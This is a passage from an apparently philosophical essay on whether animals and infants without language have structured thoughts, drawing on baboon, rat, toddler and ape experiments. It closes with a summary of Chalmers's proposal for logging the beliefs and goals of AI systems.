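Wild baboons have no such training. Each female in a troop has a rank. Families are ranked too, and normally every member of a higher family outranks every member of a lower one. With 20 adult females, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible facts of the form "*x* threatens *y*". A baboon that learned what to expect in each case separately would need to see a great many quarrels.

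Dorothy Cheney, Robert Seyfarth and Joan Silk tested what female baboons in Botswana know about rank by playing recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker. In a study published in 1995, females heard a low-ranking female grunt and a higher-ranking one give a fear bark, although females normally give fear barks to those who outrank them. The listeners looked towards the speaker for longer than when the recording also contained the grunt of a third female who outranked both. In that version, the bark could have been a response to the highest-ranking female.

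In 2003, Thore Bergman, Jacinta Beehner, Cheney and Seyfarth played baboons recordings of quarrels in which one female threatens and another screams. Some recordings matched the existing rank order, some reversed the ranks of two females from the same family, and some reversed the ranks of two females from different families. Baboons responded most strongly to reversals between families, which are more significant because they could mean that one whole family is rising above another. The researchers concluded that baboons classify one another by individual rank and by kinship at the same time.

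These results are good evidence that baboons' thoughts have parts that recombine. The calls come from individuals the listener knows, and the same individual can be the one who threatens or the one who screams. The listener's expectations depend on who has which role. If baboons had just a single unstructured response to each familiar quarrel, an unfamiliar quarrel might surprise them, but it would be hard to explain why it matters which families the two females belong to.

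Cheney and Seyfarth argue that baboons have a language of thought. In her chapter of Lurz's collection, Camp replies that theorists often assume that a thought must be like either a picture or a sentence, and so overlook other formats. One alternative is a branching diagram. Suppose family A contains females A1, A2 and A3, family B contains B1, B2 and B3, and the branches run from the highest rank to the lowest:

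- Family A: A1, A2, A3
- Family B: B1, B2, B3

If A3 threatens A2, the baboon only needs to exchange two neighbouring names on the diagram. If B1 threatens A3, either the whole of family B has to move above family A or the diagram has to stop grouping ranks by family, because an exchange within a branch cannot put B1 above A3. So the diagram accounts for the difference between the two kinds of reversal, and any female can occupy any position on it. But it cannot record that A2 is asleep or likes figs.

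Maps also have parts that recombine in regular ways, though they aren't sentences, as Camp pointed out in 2007. On a map of the garden with markers for the cat and the terrier, either marker can go anywhere, so whoever can use the map to represent the cat by the oak and the terrier by the shed can also represent them the other way round. But a map combines its parts by placing them in space, so an ordinary map can't easily show that the cat is somewhere other than the oak without showing where, or that it is up either the oak or the maple. A creature that thought in maps would meet the Generality Constraint for thoughts about location, but it couldn't have many of the thoughts we can express about the same garden.

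### Who acts on whom

To think about actions, a creature needs to distinguish the agent (the one who acts) from the patient (the one acted on). Wilson, Sauppe and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and great apes visually track event roles in similar ways*, tested whether apes do this by recording where they looked during 84 silent clips of two to ten seconds. The clips showed unfamiliar people, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans grooming, playing, eating or handling objects. The viewers were human adults, six-month-old infants, and zoo apes of the same three kinds.

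Statistical models of the viewers' gaze that distinguished agents from patients predicted the data much better than models that treated them as just two individuals, and received over 90% of the weight in a model comparison. The models also controlled for how large the two looked on screen and how much they moved. Adults and apes mostly looked back and forth between agent and patient, much as people do when preparing to describe a picture, though apes looked at the background more than adults did. Infants looked mostly at the background, and Wilson and colleagues take this contrast to suggest that apes keep track of the roles.

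The researchers had also predicted that viewers would look at agents before patients. This was clear only when the agent was handling food, which they note may just be less interesting to look at than other objects. The ape samples were small, and the orangutans watched through mesh, which may have made their gaze harder to record.

The comparison with infants is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film of one brick hitting another and setting it moving, then ran it backwards. These infants regained more interest than infants who saw the reversal of a film in which the second brick moved only after a pause. Both reversals changed the direction of movement, but only the first turned the brick that had pushed into the one that was pushed. So infants can register roles in a simple display, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge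 that their own clips may have been too complicated.

An ape's gaze could follow the roles in an event even if the ape could not recombine the participants. A test of recombination would need the same two individuals to exchange roles. Researchers could show an ape one chimpanzee grooming another until the ape lost interest, then measure whether it looks again when the second grooms the first, and whether it looks less when only their positions on the screen change. The baboon experiments come closer to such a test, although they use sounds instead of films.

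Apes' communication may show more recombination. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence in the literature that any animal uses signals to tell others who did what to whom. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported that wild bonobos combine calls in four ways that depend on the meanings of the parts. In three of them, one call seems to modify the meaning of the other instead of adding a second message. This is stronger evidence of structure in an animal's signals than we had before, but Evans's constraint would require far more than four patterns. The bonobos' thoughts could also be more or less structured than their calls.

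### Beck's argument from magnitudes

All these cases leave open whether some thoughts have parts but still fail to recombine. Beck argued that analogue magnitudes, which animals use to compare quantities, are an example. He gave the argument in a talk in 2011 and published it in the journal *Mind* in 2012. The argument concerns pigeons, but Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, restates it with the results of a study of six-month-old infants by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke:

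1. The infants can distinguish two numbers of dots only if one is at least twice the other.
2. So they can represent that 8 is less than 16, and that 12 is less than 24.
3. They cannot represent that 12 is less than 16.
4. So they have ways of representing 12 and 16, and a way of representing one number as less than another, but can't put these together.

Beck concludes that such states violate the Generality Constraint and so have nonconceptual content. He thinks it matters that animals use them in thinking as well as in perceiving, since philosophers had mostly looked for nonconceptual content in perception.

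Clarke rejects the first step, because a study's failure to find that infants distinguish 12 dots from 16 does not show that they cannot. Performance gets gradually worse as two numbers get closer, and no one has shown that discrimination stops at a particular ratio. Emily Sanford and Justin Halberda found that adults, given enough trials, could tell 50 from 51 better than chance. A model with no cut-off fitted the choices of 398 of their 410 participants better than a model on which people give up and guess. Clarke says that Beck has acknowledged the problem.

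On the same assumptions as before, the pigeon with the invented spread of 0.2 would choose correctly between 299 and 300 dots only about 50.5% of the time. An experimenter would need nearly 90,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect with a standard test. So if an ordinary experiment finds no discrimination, we learn little about what the pigeon can represent.

This rescues the constraint only if the pigeon's mistakes come from noise in measuring the dots and not from the lack of a thought. A person who understands "not" can similarly get lost in a sentence with five of them. If the pigeon's state on each occasion stands for an exact quantity, the pigeon can make the same comparison between any two such states, and noise explains why it so often gets the answer wrong. If the contents are blurred, it is less clear that the pigeon has separate thoughts of 299 and 300 to compare.

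*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, published in *Mind* in 2014, argues that if pigeons have "numerical-ish" concepts, these could meet the constraint. Suppose a pigeon can tell 38 and 40 pecks from 50 but not from each other. We could say that it has one concept for roughly 38 to 40 pecks and another for roughly 50. These concepts would not combine into the thought that 38 is less than 40, so the pigeon's inability to think it would not violate the constraint. Beck replied in the same volume.

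Any such proposal faces a problem about where one concept ends and the next begins. If the pigeon's failure to tell 38 from 40 is enough to put them under one concept, the same is true of 40 and 42, 42 and 44, and so on up to 50. But 38 and 50 were supposed to fall under different concepts. Clarke's reply avoids this problem because it does not need the pigeon to sort numbers into groups.

Clarke also gives positive evidence that these states have parts. Hilary Barth and colleagues showed five-year-olds one set of blue dots going behind a block, then a second set. The children could judge whether there were more blue dots in total than red dots on the screen, and they did equally well when they compared dots with a series of tones. They used a quantity from one scene in a calculation and compared it with a quantity of something else. The children could talk, though they could not yet count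 properly. But in 2004 Koleen McCrink and Karen Wynn found that nine-month-olds looked longer when five things and five more seemed to make five than when they made ten.

If Clarke is right, magnitudes recombine fully with one another, as the distances and directions in a bee's dance do. Evans's constraint also requires that the creature be able to combine its idea of a quantity with whatever else it can think about.

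### Cups, and the dog at the crossroads

Humans also combine thoughts with "not" and "or", which a map-like format seems badly suited to represent. The usual test of whether animals have anything similar goes back to a story associated with the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A hunting dog comes to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs the first and the second, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog appears to reason that the quarry went one of three ways, not the first and not the second, and therefore the third.

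In his chapter of Lurz's collection, Michael Rescorla proposes an explanation that combines a map with probabilities. Suppose the dog starts by treating the three paths as equally likely, and would miss the scent 5% of the time on the path the quarry took. After it sniffs the first path and finds no scent, the second and third each have a probability of about 49%. After it finds none on the second, the third has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 91%, which is high enough for the dog to take that path without sniffing. On this account, the dog keeps track of how likely the quarry is to be in each place, and no part of its state means "not" or "or".

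In the two-cup task, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows the animal that one of them is empty. Call reported in 2004 that some great apes then chose the other cup, but they could have done so simply by avoiding the empty one. In a 2016 study of young children, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey therefore used four cups in two pairs, with one sticker hidden in each pair. Once a child has seen that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance of containing one. A child who merely avoided the empty cup would treat the other three alike, and so would choose the one certain to hold a sticker about a third of the time. Children from three to five chose it more often than that, but children of two and a half did not.

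Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon reported in 2021 that baboons pass a test of this kind. So an animal without language can treat two possibilities as linked, so that ruling out one makes the other certain. Rescorla's approach can accommodate this if, when one cup turns out to be empty, the baboon shifts that cup's probability to its partner and not to all three remaining cups. This link functions partly like "or", but only for places where food might be. The test does not show that the baboon could use the same link to think that the female who screamed was either A2 or A3.

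In 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one box and then evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees stayed with their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and tended to switch when it was stronger. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees represent and weigh the evidence itself. Bermúdez had argued that this takes language, because a thinker has to put a thought into words before it can think about the reasons for it. But the dog at the crossroads would also change course if it caught a faint scent on the first path and then a strong one on the second, and to do this it would only need states that get stronger and weaker, without any thought about why.

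## Whether a creature without language thinks of a thing in one way rather than another

If some part of the dog's thought stands for the oak, we can still ask whether the dog thinks of the oak in one way rather than another, for example as the tree in front of it and not as the tree where its owner once tied it up. Frege meant his test for when two thoughts about the same thing differ to apply to people, who can tell us what they accept.

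### Frege's test without assent

According to the test, two thoughts differ if a rational person who understands both could accept one while rejecting the other. Anna doesn't realize that the man at the bus stop is her landlord, so she accepts that the man at the bus stop is friendly but rejects the thought that her landlord is. Both thoughts attribute the same property to the same man, so they must differ in how Anna thinks of him. The person has to be rational because a muddled person might accept and reject the same thought without noticing.

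Someone can believe something of a thing under one description and not under another. Philosophers and psychologists call this feature of beliefs aspectuality. Cognition and Culture's *Children’s grasp of the aspectuality of beliefs* gives the example of Sally, who believes that Cicero was a Roman orator but not that Tully was, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same man.

The test seems to need sentences. We ask Sally two questions, one with "Cicero" in it and one with "Tully". By using different names, we can present the two thoughts to her separately, and we learn from her answers which she accepts. We can't do either with a dog. If we show it the tree, it sees the tree in one particular way, and we can't ask it to consider the same tree in another.

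Bermúdez replaces assent with the explanation of behaviour. He describes the utility condition of a belief as purely extensional, meaning that it stays the same under any correct description of the things involved. Success semantics therefore can't distinguish two ways of thinking about one tree. But suppose a creature is aware of the same state of affairs on two occasions and wants the same things both times, yet behaves differently. The state of affairs can't explain the difference, so we have to mention how the creature apprehends it. We could find this out about Anna without asking her, by comparing her emails to her landlord with her chats at the bus stop.

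This approach substitutes acting on a thought for accepting it, and acting against it for rejecting it. Failing to act is weaker evidence of rejection, since a dog may not have noticed the tree or may have lost interest. The creature's actions must also make sense given how it seems to be thinking of the thing, which is as close as we can get to Frege's requirement of rationality.

The best evidence would come from a creature that learns that what it took to be two things is one thing. For example, a dog might cower from a courier in a motorcycle helmet but play with the same man when he visits bareheaded. It might then see him take the helmet off. If it greets him warmly the next time he arrives in the helmet, without having slowly got used to him, it probably had two ways of thinking of the man and has now connected them.

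### Where the food is, and which way to turn

The best-known experiments of a similar kind use rats in a plus-maze, which has four arms arranged in a cross. Suppose a rat always starts at the end of the north arm and always finds food at the end of the west arm, so it has to turn right at the junction. After some training, it runs straight to the food. It may have learned where the food is, perhaps by its position relative to a window and a radiator, or it may have learned to turn right. During training, either would lead it to the same dish.

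Starting the rat from the south arm separates them:

| Start | A rat that learned the place | A rat that learned the turn |
|---|---|---|
| North, as in training | Turns right into the west arm | Turns right into the west arm |
| South, as a test | Turns left into the west arm | Turns right into the east arm |

The psychologist Edward Tolman began this research to settle a dispute with Clark Hull (Goodman 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). Hull thought that a rat in a maze acquires habits, in which a stimulus such as the junction comes to trigger a movement. Tolman thought that the rat learns how the parts of its surroundings are related and forms expectations about them, which it can use to work out a new route.

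In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared two training tasks. In both, the rats started sometimes from one arm of a maze and sometimes from the opposite arm. In the place task, the food was always in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the response task, the researchers moved the food so that the same turn was always correct. The rats learned the place task much faster. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can acquire both dispositions, but heading for a place is simpler for them.

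This result doesn't show what a rat learns when either method would work. Hugh Blodgett and a colleague tested that in 1948. They trained rats from a single starting point in a plain room with one landmark, a reflective disc, and then moved the disc to the other side of the room. Most of the rats still made their usual turn. Later researchers used more landmarks, left them in place and moved the rat's starting point instead.

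Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, used this later design. They gave rats four training trials a day from the same start, and on days 8 and 16 they started each rat once from the opposite arm. Three minutes before these tests, they injected salt water or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into either the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, or part of the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits. The table shows what the rats mostly did.

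| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

By day 16, rats with a working caudate nucleus repeated the turn, but rats whose caudate nucleus was not working still went to the right place. So the extra training had not erased their knowledge of the place. A well-trained rat apparently stores the location of the food in one system and the turn in another, and only one of these systems controls what it does at the junction.

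Rats don't always change from place to turn. In water mazes, some researchers have found no initial preference, and others have found that rats begin with the turn and move to the place later. Goodman lists many things that affect the outcome, including stress, the time between trials and how much there is to see in the room. We therefore can't tell from its species alone which of these ways a rat thinks about food, and have to test the particular animals after their particular training.

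### Two ways of thinking or two contents

We can explain these rats' behaviour without mentioning modes of presentation. They seem to meet Bermúdez's standard, because all of them learned to find the same food in the same dish, and to explain why they did different things in the test, we have to say how each had learned to find it. But the beliefs "the food is in the west arm" and "the food is to the right of the junction" represent different states of affairs. When the rat starts from the south and the food is still in the west arm, only the first is true. Anna's case is different because, as long as both her thoughts are about this particular man, he can't be friendly as the man at the bus stop and unfriendly as the landlord, even though she thinks he can.

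We could reply that on a single training trial, a rat reaching the junction from the north may think of the dish as the one near the window or as the one on its right. These seem to be two ways of thinking of one dish. Likewise, you can think of a shop as the one opposite the church or as the one on your left. From where you stand, it's the same shop, and what you think about it has the same truth value either way. But the test from the south arm is evidence about the general beliefs, which differ in content. It doesn't show that the rat also has these momentary thoughts about the dish.

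Hull's view raises a further problem, because a rat that repeats the turn from habit may not be thinking about the location of the food at all. In 2018, Yutaka Kosaki, John Pearce and Anthony McGregor tested this by feeding some rats the expected food beforehand, so that they no longer wanted it. When these rats started from the opposite arm, significantly more of them repeated the turn than went to where the food had been. Losing interest in the food seems to have removed their reason for going to that place but left the habit. The rats that Adams overtrained on a lever showed the same pattern. So the plus-maze provides good evidence for the difference between acting on a belief and acting from habit, but weaker evidence for two ways of thinking of one thing.

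There may be different ways of thinking of the place too. Goodman points out that a rat in a room with a single disc might learn to run towards the disc without having a map of the room. A researcher could check this by moving the disc, but then "food by the disc" and "food in this part of the room" would no longer be true in the same circumstances. Any test that changes the world until two representations lead to different places likewise shows a difference in content. To find a difference only in the way of thinking, we need a single thing that the creature knows in two ways and that nobody can separate into two, like the man in the helmet.

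### Voices, faces and the look of a grape

An animal that knows a companion by both sight and sound could have two ways of thinking of one individual. In 2009, Leanne Proops, Karen McComb and David Reby tested whether horses connect the two. A horse watched a member of its herd being led past and out of sight behind a barrier. A loudspeaker near the barrier then played a whinny from either that horse or another herd member. The listener looked towards the loudspeaker sooner and for longer when the whinny came from the other horse. Proops and McComb later reported that horses also match familiar people to their voices. In 2007, Ikuma Adachi and colleagues had found something similar in dogs, which looked longer at a stranger's face on a screen if they had just heard their owner's voice.

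The horse in Proops's experiment could neither see nor hear its companion when the whinny began, so it had to remember which horse had gone behind the barrier and expect that horse's voice from there. This is more than a learned link between a sound and a look, like the one that makes us expect thunder after lightning. It also fits the findings on baboons, which know callers individually and have expectations about who will threaten whom.

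These experiments show that horses and dogs have connected the two presentations. Frege's test applies before that, when a thinker can accept something about the individual under one presentation and reject it under the other. Researchers could create such a case by letting a horse hear a hidden, unfamiliar horse, always just before good food arrives, and see the same horse at other times in silence. If it came to welcome the voice but remained wary of the sight, then lost its wariness as soon as it saw the stranger whinny, that would be much like Anna's discovery about her landlord. But a simple association between the sight and the sound might also make the horse welcome the sight. To rule that out, researchers would need to show that the horse used what it had learned from the voice in a more specific way, such as by going to the place where it had heard the stranger eating.

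Appearance-reality tests examine whether a creature can have two conflicting presentations of a thing and know which to rely on. In 2009, Carla Krachun, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had chimpanzees choose between a big grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look big. Some chimpanzees chose the grape that was really bigger, though individuals differed greatly. Children passed an adapted version of the test at four and a half but not at four.

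A chimpanzee might have passed the lens test by learning to pick whichever grape looked smaller. The researchers gave the chimpanzees a further test without lenses, in which they had to choose the smaller item to get the bigger one. They all failed, so those that had passed the lens test were probably not following that rule. In 2016, Krachun, Robert Lurz and colleagues found that some chimpanzees could also choose correctly when a mirror changed the apparent number of items or a tinted filter changed their apparent colour.

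The successful chimpanzees must have taken the grape that now looked small to be the one that was really big. To do that, they had to keep track of one grape through a change in how it looked, and act on what they knew about it rather than what they saw. They didn't have to think of the look as something in their own minds, since they could have treated the lens as an obstacle that makes sight unreliable, as we treat fog. So the result is some evidence that an animal without language can distinguish how things are from how they look, though it doesn't show that the chimpanzees meet Davidson's demand that a believer grasp the idea of a false belief.

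### Having such thoughts and attributing them

Most experiments on aspectuality have tested whether children understand it in other people, which is a different ability from having aspectual thoughts oneself. The dog that fears the man in the helmet would have two ways of thinking of him even if it did not know that anyone has thoughts. A two-year-old might likewise fail to recognise Father Christmas as her uncle and be unable to work out that her cousin has made the same mistake. We therefore learn nothing about how a child herself thinks of things when she fails one of these experiments, but to pass she has to keep one thing in mind under two aspects as well as attribute one of them to somebody else.

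In *Which Penguin Is This?* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2009), 28 infants aged about 18 months watched a woman with a key and two toy penguins. The penguins looked identical when whole, but one could be separated into two pieces. The woman repeatedly found that penguin in two pieces, put her key in the bottom half and fitted the top half on. For half of the infants, a gloved hand then assembled the two-piece penguin while she was away, and put it under a transparent cover and the one-piece penguin under an opaque cover. When she came back with her key, she could see one whole penguin.

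The woman had always found the two-piece penguin in pieces, so she should mistake the assembled one under the transparent cover for the one-piece penguin and look for the two-piece penguin under the opaque cover. The infants seem to have expected this, because they looked longer if she reached for the transparent cover. Other infants saw her watch all the preparations, and they looked longer if she reached for the opaque cover. Scott and Baillargeon concluded that 18-month-olds can attribute false beliefs about which object something is.

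However, the woman takes one penguin for another that looks the same, whereas Anna takes one man for two. The infants may also not have needed to understand identity. They could have expected the woman to want a penguin in pieces, see none under the transparent cover, and so try the opaque one. They would then need to think about what kind of thing she expected to find, but not about which individual penguin she took it to be.

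The same difficulty arises with a 2010 experiment by Victoria Southgate, Coralie Chevallier and Gergely Csibra. A woman put an unfamiliar toy in each of two boxes, and somebody swapped the toys while she was out. When she returned, she pointed to one box and asked 17-month-olds for the "sefo" in it, and they tended to give her the toy from the other box. The philosopher Pierre Jacob suggested in Cognition and Culture that the toddlers might be aware that she thought of the toy she wanted in two ways, correctly as the one she had put in that box and incorrectly as the one now in it. Csibra replied that they needed only to reason that she wanted the toy she believed was in that box, and that this toy was now in the other one. Almost any false belief about where something is can be redescribed in Jacob's way, so an experiment has to rule out the simpler reasoning to count as a test of aspectuality.

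### One system or two

Researchers disagree about why children pass spoken false-belief tests only at about four, even though infants seem to succeed on tests without speech. Baillargeon, Carruthers and others defend a one-system account, on which infants already attribute beliefs as adults do. Scott and Baillargeon think younger children represent a person's false belief but have trouble using it to answer a question, because they have to call it up while holding back what they themselves know.

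Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that humans have two systems for tracking beliefs, an early one that is fast and simple and a later one that is slower and more flexible. The early system tracks what they call registration. Someone registers a thing at a place if that is where she last encountered it, and the child expects her to act as if it were still there. The child can therefore predict that a person will look for a toy in the box where she left it. But registration is a relation between a person, a thing and a place, and it holds regardless of how the thing looked to the person. If a puppet looks like a granny from one side and a wolf from the other, someone who registers the granny behind a screen also registers the wolf there, because they are one puppet. So on this account, young children should be able to track false beliefs about location but not about identity.

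Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in *Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?* using toys that turn inside out, such as a bunny that becomes a carrot. In their first experiment, a puppet called Susi left a toy in a box that was hard to open. In the location version, an adult moved the toy to another box, either behind Susi's back or while she watched. Susi then struggled to open the original box. If Susi missed the move, a toddler who realises that she is mistaken about where the toy is has a reason to open the other box for her. If Susi saw the move, she must want the original box for some other reason, and the toddler should help her open it.

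In the identity version, the adult turned the bunny into a carrot, again with or without Susi's knowledge, and later took the carrot out in front of her. When Susi struggled with the empty box, a toddler who understood her mistake could hand her the carrot, which was the toy she wanted. The researchers analysed responses from 64 children averaging about two and a half years old, and from 96 slightly younger children in a second experiment with better-matched tasks. In both experiments, toddlers' help depended on whether the person was mistaken about where the toy was, but not reliably on whether she was mistaken about what it was.

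The two-systems account predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. A result can be statistically significant in one task and not in another even when the tasks don't differ significantly. When Fizke and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake directly, they found a difference in the first experiment but not in the second. They call their findings "not particularly strong or unambiguous".

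Jacob doubts that the toddlers took Susi to be mistaken. In Cognition and Culture's *Are human toddlers unable to understand the aspectuality of a puppet’s belief*, he points out that Susi could fail to know that the carrot is the bunny without believing that they are two toys. She may have no view, and toddlers might treat ignorance differently from a mistake. They might also assume that she does know. A toy's location changes from moment to moment, but it is a lasting fact about this toy that it turns from a bunny into a carrot. The toddlers had just learned this from a friendly adult and could have supposed that everyone knew it.

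In *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind*, Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018) avoided this problem by using toys that look exactly alike. In the location version, a woman put two toy pigs in a box, and a second adult moved one of them to a bag while she was out. In the identity version, she put only one pig in the box, and the second adult took it out and left it on the table while she was out. When she came back, she said it was another pig and that she now had two, and put it in the box. In both versions, she later took out one pig and kept searching the box for a second. The other toddlers saw versions in which she knew what had happened. The table covers the 53 two-year-olds who responded clearly in two trials.

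| What the woman believed | Gave her a toy or showed her the bag both times | Helped her search the box both times | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the pig had moved | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Didn't know that the pig had moved | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Knew that it was the same pig | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Thought that there were two pigs | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The toddlers, though not all of them, responded to her mistake about location but showed no sign of responding to her mistake about identity. Children aged three to six who answered questions about similar scenes found the two versions equally hard, and those who did well on one tended to do well on the other. This fits the two-systems account, on which the later system handles both kinds of belief.

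The last row has another possible explanation. The woman said she had two pigs, and the toddlers had not seen what was in the box at the start. A toddler who trusted her might have concluded that there was a second pig in the box and helped her look for it. That toddler would have failed to realize that the woman was wrong, rather than misunderstood how she thought of the pig.

Butterfill and Apperly suggested an experiment with a two-sided puppet to distinguish between the accounts. Grazzani, Conte and Datteri (2026), in *False belief attribution in toddlers*, ran a version of it with 50 children aged 20 to 24 months. The children first played with a puppet that was a granny on one side and a wolf on the other. They then watched one of two films of a woman sitting behind a screen. In one film, she saw the wolf at one edge of the screen, left the room while the puppet turned round, and later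 saw the granny leave from the other edge. She then reached behind the screen for the wolf. In the other film, she saw the puppet turn round, so she had no reason to think the wolf was still there, but she reached for it anyway.

Toddlers who understood how the puppet had looked to her should have looked longer at the second film, but the toddlers in the study did not. On average, they looked for 1.8 seconds at the area where she was reaching in the second film and for 2.4 seconds in the first, and the difference was not statistically significant.

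Grazzani and colleagues present the study as exploratory and advise caution. They calculated that 45 children would give them a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but that figure applies when every child sees both films. With 25 toddlers watching each film, the chance is about 40% at the usual threshold for significance and about 20% at the stricter one they used. They also had no version of the film in which the mistake was about location, so we don't know whether these toddlers would have responded to that simpler mistake.

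Together, the studies give some support to the idea that two-year-olds can deal with mistakes about location before they can deal with mistakes about identity. But in a 2015 experiment, 18-month-olds helped an adult differently depending on whether she knew what a deceptive-looking object really was, at least with some of the objects. Oktay-Gür and colleagues say they don't know how to reconcile these findings with their own. Nobody has yet given the same young children all the tasks, which would show whether the disagreement comes from differences between the children or between the tasks. Both accounts also rely on earlier findings about infants and location, some of which other researchers have failed to replicate.

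### What apes understand of how others see things

In 2009, Scott and Baillargeon knew of no clear evidence that other primates attribute false beliefs. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which an actor dressed as an ape hid while a person watched, then moved after the person left. When the person came back, most of the apes that looked at either hiding place looked first at the one where the person should wrongly have expected to find the disguised actor. In 2017, David Buttelmann and colleagues reported that apes also distinguish true from false beliefs in a version of the helping task.

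Both experiments concern location, so an ape that kept track only of what people had registered could pass them. In 2016, Katja Karg, Martin Schmelz, Call and Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees understand how something looks to another chimpanzee. Two chimpanzees competed for two sticks of food. The chimpanzee being tested could see that the sticks were the same size, but from the competitor's side one looked bigger. The competitor chose first, out of the other's sight. A chimpanzee that understood how the sticks looked from the competitor's side should then have avoided the one that looked bigger from there, because the competitor had probably taken it.

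The chimpanzees did avoid that stick. However, they preferred it when they had no competitor, so they may have assumed that the other chimpanzee would prefer it too. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove the preference, the chimpanzees chose at random, whereas six-year-old children had passed without such a preference. The results with the grapes show that some chimpanzees can allow for a misleading appearance in their own case, but there is no good evidence that they can work out how a thing appears to someone else.

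### Whether thinking about thoughts takes language

Bermúdez would not be surprised. He holds that animals can think about the world but can't in principle think about thoughts. Butterfill sets out his argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. To think about a thought, a creature must think about its vehicle, meaning whatever carries the thought, such as a sentence or an image. Bermúdez takes this from Dummett.
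2. Thinking about a thought in the relevant way involves conscious access to it, so its vehicle must be something of which the creature can be conscious.
3. The only vehicles that could play this role are sentences of a public language.

Bermúdez concludes that creatures without a public language can't think about thoughts. He also concludes that they lack the concepts we express with words such as "not" and "every". He claims that a creature can use the concept *not* only if it can think about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, which is thinking about thoughts. He allows animals a simpler substitute, protonegation, which applies to a property and not to a whole thought. A dog could then think of a path as scentless without thinking that it is not the case that the path has a scent.

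Butterfill replies that Bermúdez states his claim about *not* without arguing for it. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about the cat, and doesn't seem to be thinking about the truth of any thought. If the ability to think about the truth of thoughts is required but never used, Bermúdez needs to explain why it is required. Butterfill also objects to Bermúdez's argument for public language, which proceeds by eliminating the alternatives. Bermúdez admits that we have little idea what carries the thoughts of animals, so he can't have eliminated whatever does. And even if he had eliminated every alternative, that would not explain why we should be able to think only about thoughts that we can put into sentences.

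*In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (Lurz 2007) argues that, on one reading, Bermúdez's argument depends on an implausible empirical assumption and so doesn't threaten research on whether animals attribute mental states. On a reading that would threaten this research, Lurz thinks a parallel argument would show that animals can't do the simple reasoning about conditions and causes that Bermúdez says they can. He adds that the argument may confuse a thought with its vehicle, or the vehicle with whatever a thinker uses to keep that thought in mind.

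Confusing a thought with its vehicle seems most damaging when the thought is someone else's. If a chimpanzee could think that its rival believes the food is gone, it would be thinking about the rival's thought without needing any idea of what carries that thought in the rival's head.

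## Attributing beliefs and goals to artificial systems

Davidson thought that belief requires language, and Bermúdez thought that thinking about thoughts does. Dogs and chimpanzees have no language, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce it fluently. These models learn to predict what comes next in huge amounts of human text, and their developers then usually train them further to give answers that people rate highly. They can produce sentences about their own beliefs and desires, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether they have any.

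### A log of thoughts

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand. Many of them look for concepts, for example by finding a pattern of activity in a network that goes with cats. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that we also need to know the system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. If a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition it represents, we may not know its attitude to that proposition. A system might represent that a certain group often fails to get loans because it takes this to be true, or because it aims to bring it about.

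Chalmers's long-term goal is a thought log, which lists an artificial system's attitudes over time. A second system would produce the log from the facts about the first system's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A complete log might never end, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log could instead include only the thoughts active at the time, or only the most important ones.

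Chalmers compares attributing beliefs and goals to AI systems with radical interpretation, a project of the 1970s. Davidson's interpreter starts from a person's behaviour and works out what he believes, desires and means. David Lewis's interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what happens inside him. Chalmers adds a computational version, which starts from a network's structure, weights (the connection strengths set by training), activity, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody has the data Lewis imagined about a person or a dog. Researchers have nearly all the corresponding data about an AI system, but they lack a theory for working out its beliefs and goals from that data.

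According to Chalmers, most existing theories of what a state represents rely on one or both of two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. On the use principle, its content depends on what it leads the system to do. The psychologists who listed what sets off Fido's bone-recogniser relied on the information principle, while success semantics relies on the use principle. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone.

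He avoids the dispute about machine minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. These attitudes may be all an engineer needs, but Davidson's heat-seeking missile has them too. So a log of generalized attitudes could be accurate even if Davidson was right that the missile has no beliefs.

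### When several logs fit

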